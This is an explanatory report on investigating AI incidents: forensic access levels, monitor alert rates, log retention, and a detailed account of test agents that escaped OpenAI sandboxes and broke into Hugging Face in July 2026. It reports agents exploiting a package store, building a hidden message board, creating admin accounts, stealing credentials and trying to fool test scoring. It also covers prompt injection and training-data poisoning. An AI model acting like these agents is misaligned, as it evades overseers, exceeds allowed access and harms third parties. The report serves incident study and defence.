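# Forensics, attribution and early warning for AI incidents and crises

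## What forensics, tracing and early warning mean for AI systems

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after something has gone wrong. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why, and which component or person caused the harm. Tracing is the part of that work that links behaviour seen from outside, such as commands run on a victim's server, to the account behind it and the person or organisation that holds the account. Early warning means watching for signs that a danger is growing. All of this work depends on someone having decided to keep records.

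In this report, "AI forensics" means investigating AI systems. The term can also mean using AI in ordinary digital forensics, for instance to sort the files on a seized laptop. Baggili and Behzadan proposed a field for investigating AI systems in 2020. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) finds that the field's literature has since fragmented, with most studies tied to one type of system or to an unstated assumption about how much the investigator can see.

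### Incidents, emergencies and crises

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Forensics mostly deals with incidents, while early warning mostly involves looking for hazards.

Neither definition measures severity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises a severity scale that Nguyen (2025) drew up for The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. On this scale, an *incident* is limited in scope, does not spill over widely, and causes repairable damage. An *emergency* moves faster and calls for immediate national or even international intervention. A *crisis* is a disruption that causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors. "Incident"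 can therefore mean any harmful event or only the mildest kind.

One case that Gomez and colleagues include in their tests fits the narrow sense. After a maintainer rejected an AI coding agent's proposed change to a piece of software, the agent researched the maintainer and targeted them publicly, causing real but local damage. An espionage campaign from the same set of cases looks more like an emergency. A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up intrusions into critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the operation.

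The clearest example of a crisis comes from outside AI. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to the policy institute Chatham House, the attack encrypted files at over 34% of the trusts that run services in Britain's National Health Service, and cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion.

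The boundaries between these levels are imprecise and depend partly on how events turn out, which nobody knows at the time. Governments have started to plan around them anyway. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. People also disagree about where the thresholds for escalation should lie.

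### The questions an inquiry must answer

An inquiry into an AI incident has at least five questions to answer, and it can answer some of them without answering the rest.

- What happened? The answer is a sequence of actions and effects, with times.
- Why did it happen? The operator (whoever deployed the agent) may have asked for the harmful act. Someone else may have planted an instruction in a document that the agent read, or corrupted the data that shaped the model. It is also possible that nobody attacked anything, and that a system working as built produced a bad result.
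- Which model was involved, in which version, and had anyone modified it?
- Whose account did it run on? An account is not yet a person, since people share accounts and thieves steal them.
- Is it still going on? The same agent may be running in other sessions, or may have left itself a way back in.

Responders can contain an attack before anyone formally attributes it. By the evening of the WannaCry attack, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name, and the formal attribution to a group linked to North Korea came later. The coding agent's conduct was public, but Gomez and colleagues list both its operator and its underlying model as unidentified. Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was involved at all. When Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody confirmed that an AI system had contributed, and the accused already had a basic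 knowledge of toxicology.

### How an agent works, and who sees which part

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which lets it act as well as write. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted so that it can continue a text. By itself, the model only produces text and retains nothing from one call to the next. Ordinary software around the model supplies everything else.

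The software starts each turn of the loop by assembling the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, any documents retrieved for it, and the results of earlier steps. The software sends the context to the provider, the company that hosts the model. The model typically writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, and then produces either an answer or a *tool call*, which is a request to run a command, fetch a page or make a payment. The software checks the call against its rules and, if they permit it, carries it out, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back. A session is one continuous run of the loop and may include hundreds of turns. Many agents also have a *memory*, notes that the software saves and loads into later contexts, so a sentence the agent picked up on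 Monday can affect what it does on Friday.

These parts sit on different companies' machines, and so do the records of them.

| Part | What it holds | Who can usually examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, and the training data and settings that produced them | The developer, which is often also the provider |
| Surrounding software | The loop, the permission rules, the configuration | The operator |
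| Context | The text the model received at each step | The operator if the software logs it; the provider if it retains requests |
| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | The provider; some operators receive only a summary, or nothing |
| Tool calls | Each requested action and its result | The operator; the provider, for whatever passes through the model |
| Memory | Notes carried between sessions | The operator, unless the provider stores them |

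A victim outside this arrangement sees none of it. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company has only its own logs of connections, commands and changed files, and it may not be able to tell from these whether the intruder was a person, a script or an agent.

The division of roles between provider and operator also varies. Anyone can download a model with openly published weights and run it on their own hardware, in which case no provider has a log to search. By contrast, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator of the agents in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

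### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access, since no investigator is likely to see everything. In their hypothetical example, a financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, with a store of reference documents and a tool for executing transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, the firm and a regulator all investigate.

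*White-box access* means having the model's weights, saved training checkpoints, training data and the process that produced the model. The provider has this access, so it can compare the weights with a known good copy, look for hidden triggers, examine the model's internal activity, and estimate which training examples contributed to a behaviour. In the invented case, it reports with high confidence that the steering is linked to poisoned examples in the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). But on large models these techniques are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to treat their results as indicators, not proof.

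With *grey-box access*, an investigator can examine the deployment but not the model inside it. The firm can collect its logs, prompts, document store, tool-call records and configuration, put events in chronological order, and replay inputs against the components it controls. It finds that the suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. These findings rule out some explanations and leave the firm with medium confidence in its account. Grey-box access is the most common level of access in practice, and people who have it are most often the first to detect an incident.

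*Black-box access* covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside. The regulator can query the system repeatedly or study a substitute model built to imitate it. These tests can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in what it was given to read. By the time the regulator starts, the provider has already updated the model.

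Real access is patchier than this, and an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their scheme as a scaffold that has not yet been evaluated across a body of real investigations. Still, it highlights that the party first harmed by an AI incident usually cannot access the weights and training data, which are often the best evidence of a cause.

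### Why ordinary digital forensics is not enough

Digital forensics has mature standards for handling evidence. They cover data that disappears quickly, evidence spread over many machines, and the chain of custody, the documented record of who has handled each item. All of that carries over to AI systems. The assumption that an investigator can re-examine a preserved copy fits AI systems poorly.

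A copy of a disk gives the same data on every reading, but a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually draws among them at random. In an agent the differences compound, because each output becomes part of the next input. One different command early on leads to different results, which lead to different commands. Even with the randomness removed, the outcome would still depend on the model version, the state of the document store, what the tools returned that day and how the provider routed the request, and providers sometimes change models without notice. Failing to reproduce an event is therefore weak evidence that it happened differently, and reproducing it shows only that the system *can* behave that way.

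Another difficulty is that attackers can influence an agent through natural language. A conventional intrusion often involves a malicious program whose code an analyst can examine. An agent can be redirected by an ordinary sentence on a web page or in an email, a technique called *prompt injection*, which works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The sentence need not look like an attack to a virus scanner or to a person skimming the logs. Text can also influence a model through its training data, long before any session begins, without a break-in for an investigator to find. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, which planted Kremlin-aligned disinformation in the material that AI companies collect for training. The media-rating company NewsGuard audited ten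 major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time.

Evidence is also divided between companies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Participants described contracts with confidentiality terms that stop the parties from seeing each other's data. After a harm, nobody can then trace whether the fault arose in the base model, the fine-tuning, the software that connects the model to other systems or the way a customer used it, and each company can plausibly blame another. Participants also said that investigators frequently cannot determine which system was involved, how it differed from its base model or where else it was running. Without knowing where else it was running, investigators may be unable to tell whether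 the harm is continuing. These are views that drew support in the discussion, not measurements, but they are consistent with what the three levels of access would suggest.

Pooling AI developers' data would help, though not in every case. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger before harm occurs, and that they have the least incentive to report it. But the Russian influence campaigns in their sample left no signal in any developer's systems, and it was intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors who found them.

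### Detection rates and the base-rate effect

Early warning inside a company usually relies on a monitor, an automated system that reads agent activity and raises alerts. A monitor's *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The chance that a particular alert is real depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all sessions that are harmful.

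Suppose that a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and that its monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Staff receive some 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real, fewer than one in a hundred. In general, with true-positive rate *t*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

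share of alerts that are real = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the fraction's denominator. A monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would do little better, with 10 real alerts in 1,010. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would give 9 real alerts in about 109. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine harmless sessions in a million.

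At five minutes each, people would need 84 hours to read 1,009 alerts. A second automated check can reduce the number they have to read. If it passes 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alerts remain. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two monitors built on similar models may well make mistakes on the same sessions.

Outside information changes the result much more. Suppose a victim's logs show the hour of an attack and the address it came from, and the provider finds 1,000 matching sessions, including all ten harmful ones. The base rate rises from 0.001% to 1%. The original monitor again flags nine harmful sessions, but now raises about one false alarm.

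## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, from first signs to attribution

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies investigated. At first, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had attacked another company, while Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know whose agents were behind it. On 20 July the companies discovered that they were investigating the same event.

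Most public information about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet. An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially, took part.

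### The first signs, April and May

Agents began to use Artifactory in unintended ways months before July. OpenAI dates the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April in the table of events at the end of its report. Its narrative starts on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. The software developer Willison (2026) drew a timeline from an OpenAI conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and it also starts in May. A stray file is weak evidence of danger, and OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed one at the time. But the files showed that agents could write to a place that other agents could read.

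On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and started adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared Artifactory credentials, so they could read and leave notes without breaking into anything. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. On 26 May, relying partly on tips from the board, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch pages from the internet.

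According to OpenAI, around the same date one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. These were the two main elements of the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

Some of the early activity also took place on Hugging Face's platform. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face access token that someone had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents used six such tokens to create a repository, and used one to set up a relay for web traffic on the platform. These agents had reached the internet through a separate service that OpenAI provided for that purpose. To Hugging Face, the activity probably looked like customers using their own accounts. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion.

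### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited another flaw in Artifactory to become administrators, and within about twenty minutes created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for services that respond. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

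OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its report. One plausible explanation is that suspicious activity is normal in a test where agents are meant to attack software, so most alerts will be false alarms. But the test was supposed to stay inside its sandboxes, and the responders had found that it had not.

The run continued, and agents installed scripts that let them execute commands inside Artifactory. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the service and brought it down. Monitoring raised another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the agents' scripts, and they treated the matter as a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt copy was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw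 to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or what it implied. They had repaired the server without dealing with the behaviour that had damaged it. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt copy came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

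### The intrusion, and what Hugging Face could see

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent used a specially crafted dataset to make a Hugging Face production server return secrets from its configuration. Agents first ran their own command on a production server at 16:07. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform.

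Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it uses language models to sort through its security signals, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise. It did not give the time of detection, but wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend" and that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July or soon after. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost time because of the weekend.

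Hugging Face's staff closed the two routes the intruder had used to run code, removed the intruder from the affected systems, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing credentials. They also reported the attack to law enforcement.

While they were doing this, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside base. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face used the recovered logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and matched them against its platform's records. Victims normally lack such logs, but Hugging Face had them because the agents had worked from a machine outside OpenAI whose logs it could reach.

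Even so, the logs did not identify the attacker. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. It suggested either a jailbroken commercially hosted model or an openly downloadable model without safeguards, but both suggestions were wrong.

### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's own systems already contained records of the attack, but Hugging Face's disclosure included no server name, account name or other specific detail that OpenAI could have searched those records for.

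The next lead came from a different attack, in which the agents targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure again. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. Nothing about the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Investigators linked the alert to ExploitGym and then found that an earlier run had stored its tools and stolen data in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name and calls Organization 1.

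On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In its investigation, it had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

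Some of these matches were stronger evidence than others. Two unconnected thieves can have the same credential, and OpenAI treats that match as showing only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The Organization 1 account was not conclusive either, because the agents had found its leaked password in a public archive, where a stranger could also have found it. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran. Together, the three matches made coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

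The companies compared details only because OpenAI, as a routine courtesy, asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials. Neither company has described having a procedure for finding the match.

### Stopping the agents

OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the damage to its own systems happened during that time. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took full control of a machine that hosted Artifactory, and created a new administrator account.

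In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried message-board traffic and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, denied outbound network access to workloads in that research environment, and removed Artifactory from the environment. OpenAI also preserved the agents' files at Organization 1 before removing them from public view, and started to rebuild the compromised cluster.

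On 19 July, agents powered by a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to create new administrator credentials. Stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough, because anyone who found the keys could get back in without needing a hidden program.

Finding every copy of the research model took longer still. Teams reported that all workloads using its family of models had stopped by 23 July, and OpenAI locked down the weights. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after learning that its agents were responsible.

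### How long each step took

Most of the delays can be calculated from OpenAI's timestamps. In the table below, "first breach" means 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production server first leaked its secrets. Counting instead from the first command an agent ran on that server would shorten the delays after the breach by about eleven and a half hours.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
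| First internet access through Artifactory to first breach | 26 May, 18:24 | 11 July, 04:38 | 45 days |
| First security alert to first breach | 27 June | 11 July | 14 days |
| Renewed internet access to first breach | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 5 hours |
| First breach to OpenAI's next alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| First breach to attribution | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | about 9 days |
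| Hugging Face's disclosure to attribution | 16 July | 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the first steps to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The eight days between breach and alert make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI, and OpenAI describes no alert of its own about the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have remained unaware of the breach for much longer, unless Hugging Face had first traced the hostname to OpenAI.

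The three days after 8 July were the last chance to prevent the breach. OpenAI says the monitoring of agents' chains of thought it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### Detection, interpretation and escalation

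Warnings failed at OpenAI in three ways at different times: nobody saw the danger, someone saw it but misjudged it, and someone who understood it did not reach anyone able to act.

Detection failed between 8 and 19 July. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory. OpenAI does not mention any alert from the blocked attempt.

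On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and responders established what was going on, but they misjudged its significance. They decided that agents talking to each other and moving through the network did not require an end to the test, so a more sensitive tool would have changed nothing. On 5 July, responders saw the danger as a compromised server, so they looked for the flaw and closed it. This was sensible but not enough, because the same agents then looked for another way through. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

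Throughout this period, OpenAI failed to escalate warning signs properly. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders of 27 June had found it again, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about it. Had they known, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations switched off, because the agents had already found more than one way out and had been passing the methods on. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

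According to a *New York Times* article of 29 September, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The newspaper saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no additional security measures followed. If this account is accurate, it describes a different kind of failure, in which decision-makers received a warning and chose speed. The warnings were general and did not predict this attack. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the exchange.

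OpenAI's main problem before the breach was how people handled information they already had, and a lack of information became the main problem only after 8 July.

### Where the accounts differ

The two companies agree on the main course of events but counted different things because they had different evidence. OpenAI lists servers, credentials and code repositories that its agents reached. Hugging Face focused more on its customers and found that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym.

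Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI allowed two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine agent transcripts. The groups concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had thousands of the agents' commands but not their written reasoning.

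At the end of July, after learning more, Hugging Face corrected its account to say that the agents had hacked an unsecured application run by a Modal customer, not Modal itself (Fortune, 2026). The distinction matters for attribution because an investigator who saw an address belonging to Modal could easily have blamed the wrong company.

OpenAI's account changed in more important ways. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described how its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers and added that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." This suggested that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. The August report makes clear that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and that the link to the attack emerged through the exchange with Hugging Face. The first statement also called the main model "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI described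 it as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release.

OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of the missed warnings on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary says they "should have". Only in the summary does OpenAI admit that it fell short, which is the fairer description given what staff knew on 27 June.

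Forlini also lists what OpenAI left out of the technical report: the prompt that the agents received, any code, and the most striking messages from the board. The missing messages matter less than the rest, since OpenAI printed several of them in its summary. The missing prompt is a more serious gap, because without it outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to stay within their test.

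Outsiders have not been able to check much of the chronology either. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that METR and Redwood could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excludes a team's noticing the message board in May, the alert of 19 July and the attribution on 20 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but for those events the public still depends largely on OpenAI's word. State authorities may be able to check more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

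The known extent of the agents' activity has also grown. On 28 July, OpenAI described a "small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts in the Hugging Face incident. In early September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of these cases were unrelated to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI still considers the most severe. More than two months after the attribution, OpenAI was still reviewing past activity.

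## The records an investigation needs

Hugging Face could reconstruct the July intrusion in detail because, by luck, the agents had left logs on an outside machine that it could reach. *Forensic readiness* means deciding before any incident what evidence an investigation would need, and arranging for that evidence to exist and be trustworthy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, argues that this work belongs in the design and running of an agent and cannot wait until something goes wrong. Much of what shapes an agent's actions exists only while the agent is running.

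### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence into activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools. To explain a single action, an investigator would want at least the following, most of which the operator holds.

- The full context at each step, including the system prompt and, where the provider releases it, the chain of thought. The log needs the text that the model received, which can differ from what the tools sent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software did not show it all the error messages.
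- The model's version and settings, such as how much randomness the software allowed. The operator knows which model it requested, but often only the provider can confirm which version answered.
- Retrieved documents as they read at the time, with their sources. The operator can save these. The web page itself may have changed by the time anyone looks.
- Memory, both what the agent wrote and what it later read. Pustozerova and colleagues add this to earlier proposals because attackers can tamper with an agent's memory.
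- Tool calls with their results, failures included. Suppose a support agent gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from loading a customer's order history. Without the failed call, the advice looks like poor reasoning. Any outside service that the agent called may have its own record.
- Timestamps, plus identifiers that link one entry to the next. Agents often run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree, so times alone can put events in the wrong order.
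- The authority the agent acted under: its owner, its credentials, the permissions in force and any human approval. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, wants software outside the model to make and record each authorisation decision. OpenAI's agents shared their Artifactory credentials, so a credential in that server's log could not by itself show which agent had acted.

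### What survived on an OpenClaw machine

Few operators deliberately keep all of these records, so investigators often have to rely on what an agent saves by default. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. OpenClaw sends its requests to an outside provider's model, so the computer holds only the operator's side of the evidence.

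Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual Linux machine and carried out a series of actions, from set-up to ordinary requests, saving a copy of the whole disk after each one. They compared each copy with the previous one to see which files the action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They filtered out background changes and checked what they recovered against what they had typed.

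Many records survived, and the session transcripts were the most informative. They hold the user's messages, any reasoning the provider returned, and each tool call with its result. Messages that arrived through Telegram also included the sender's name and user number. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw keeps its transcript, only renaming the file and removing it from an index. Old copies of the configuration file let an investigator estimate which settings applied on a given date.

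OpenClaw also records tool calls in its runtime logs. A call that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. However, when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an owner who restarts a misbehaving agent may destroy the evidence needed for this check.

Other things were missing or unreliable:

- OpenClaw does not store the context it sends to the model. An investigator has to approximate it from the transcript, the memory files and the configuration, and the transcript does not show edits that a user made to those files directly.
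- The list of tools available to the model did not reliably survive. Snapshots of it appear in the runtime logs, without a link to a particular session.
- The reasoning was only as complete as the provider made it. For models such as Claude and Gemini, providers return summaries instead of the full text, though Gruber and Hilgert found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative.
- Identical requests left different traces. Asked to set a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or might edit a file of periodic tasks. The absence of a scheduled job therefore does not show that nobody asked for a reminder.

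The study examined only the disk, on one operating system. It did not cover working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last. OpenClaw may also leave more evidence than other agent software. Gruber and Hilgert compare it with AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together, from which an earlier study recovered no structured record of tool calls.

### How long providers keep their side

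The provider's copy of the records matters most when the operator's machine is gone or belongs to a suspect. A provider can search for the account behind an attack only in records it still has, and most providers keep the content of requests for a month or two.

By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API, the service through which other software calls its models, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a 30-day limit for API content, with much longer periods for material that its classifiers flag. For its most capable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* turns 30 days into a minimum. Google's *Additional usage policies* covers its Gemini API, and Google has separate terms for its cloud platform. These were the terms in November 2026:

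| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or responses, with some exceptions | Not applicable |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged content | Prompts and responses; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
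| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days by default |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts under investigation after a flag | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Several of these rows have exceptions. Google Cloud's 90-day logs cover prompts but not the model's answers, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. If an agent uses an outside tool server, that server's own policy covers the data sent to it. Customers can also keep their own copies. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the Gemini API has logged calls for the developer by default in projects created since 26 October 2026. Those logs also expire after 55 days at most unless the developer saves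 them to a dataset.

Investigations often start after a 30-day retention period has ended. Goli cites an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The affected agency, Services Australia, did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. If a customer had been running that agent on standard 30-day terms, the provider's copy of an unflagged session would have expired 54 days before the agency learned of the incident. The same limit would have hampered the Hugging Face inquiry. When OpenAI linked its agents to that attack on 20 July, a 30-day log would have reached back only to 20 June, more than five weeks after the first message-board notes.

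The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises a system gradually.

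### The dispute over keeping more

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention mainly as a way to detect misuse. It gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look harmless alone, so the company needs to examine them together. Investigators also want long retention because nobody knows in advance which ordinary-looking session will matter.

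Many customers cannot accept it, because banks, hospitals and law firms send material that only certain people may lawfully see. More than 100 organisations advised on Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a plan to let customers hold the monitoring data themselves. A store of transcripts is also worth stealing. OpenClaw keeps its provider keys and its Telegram token in the same directory as its transcripts, so a thief who copied it would get working credentials as well as conversations. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried about leaks from incident reports and attacks on the systems that collect them.

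OpenAI previewed a similar scheme in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In both schemes, the content can stay in storage that the customer controls while automated systems scan it for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic sends alerts to the customer and does not require review by its own staff.

These schemes answer the privacy objection well, but they complicate forensics. If the attacker is the customer, or has taken over the customer's cloud account, the attacker controls the evidence and has reason to withhold it. OpenAI says that customers can choose to share information to support an investigation, but they can also refuse. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate severe risks, and then keep and read flagged content. But it must first notify the customer in writing,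 and it cannot recover earlier content that it did not keep.

### Hash chains, and what they cannot catch

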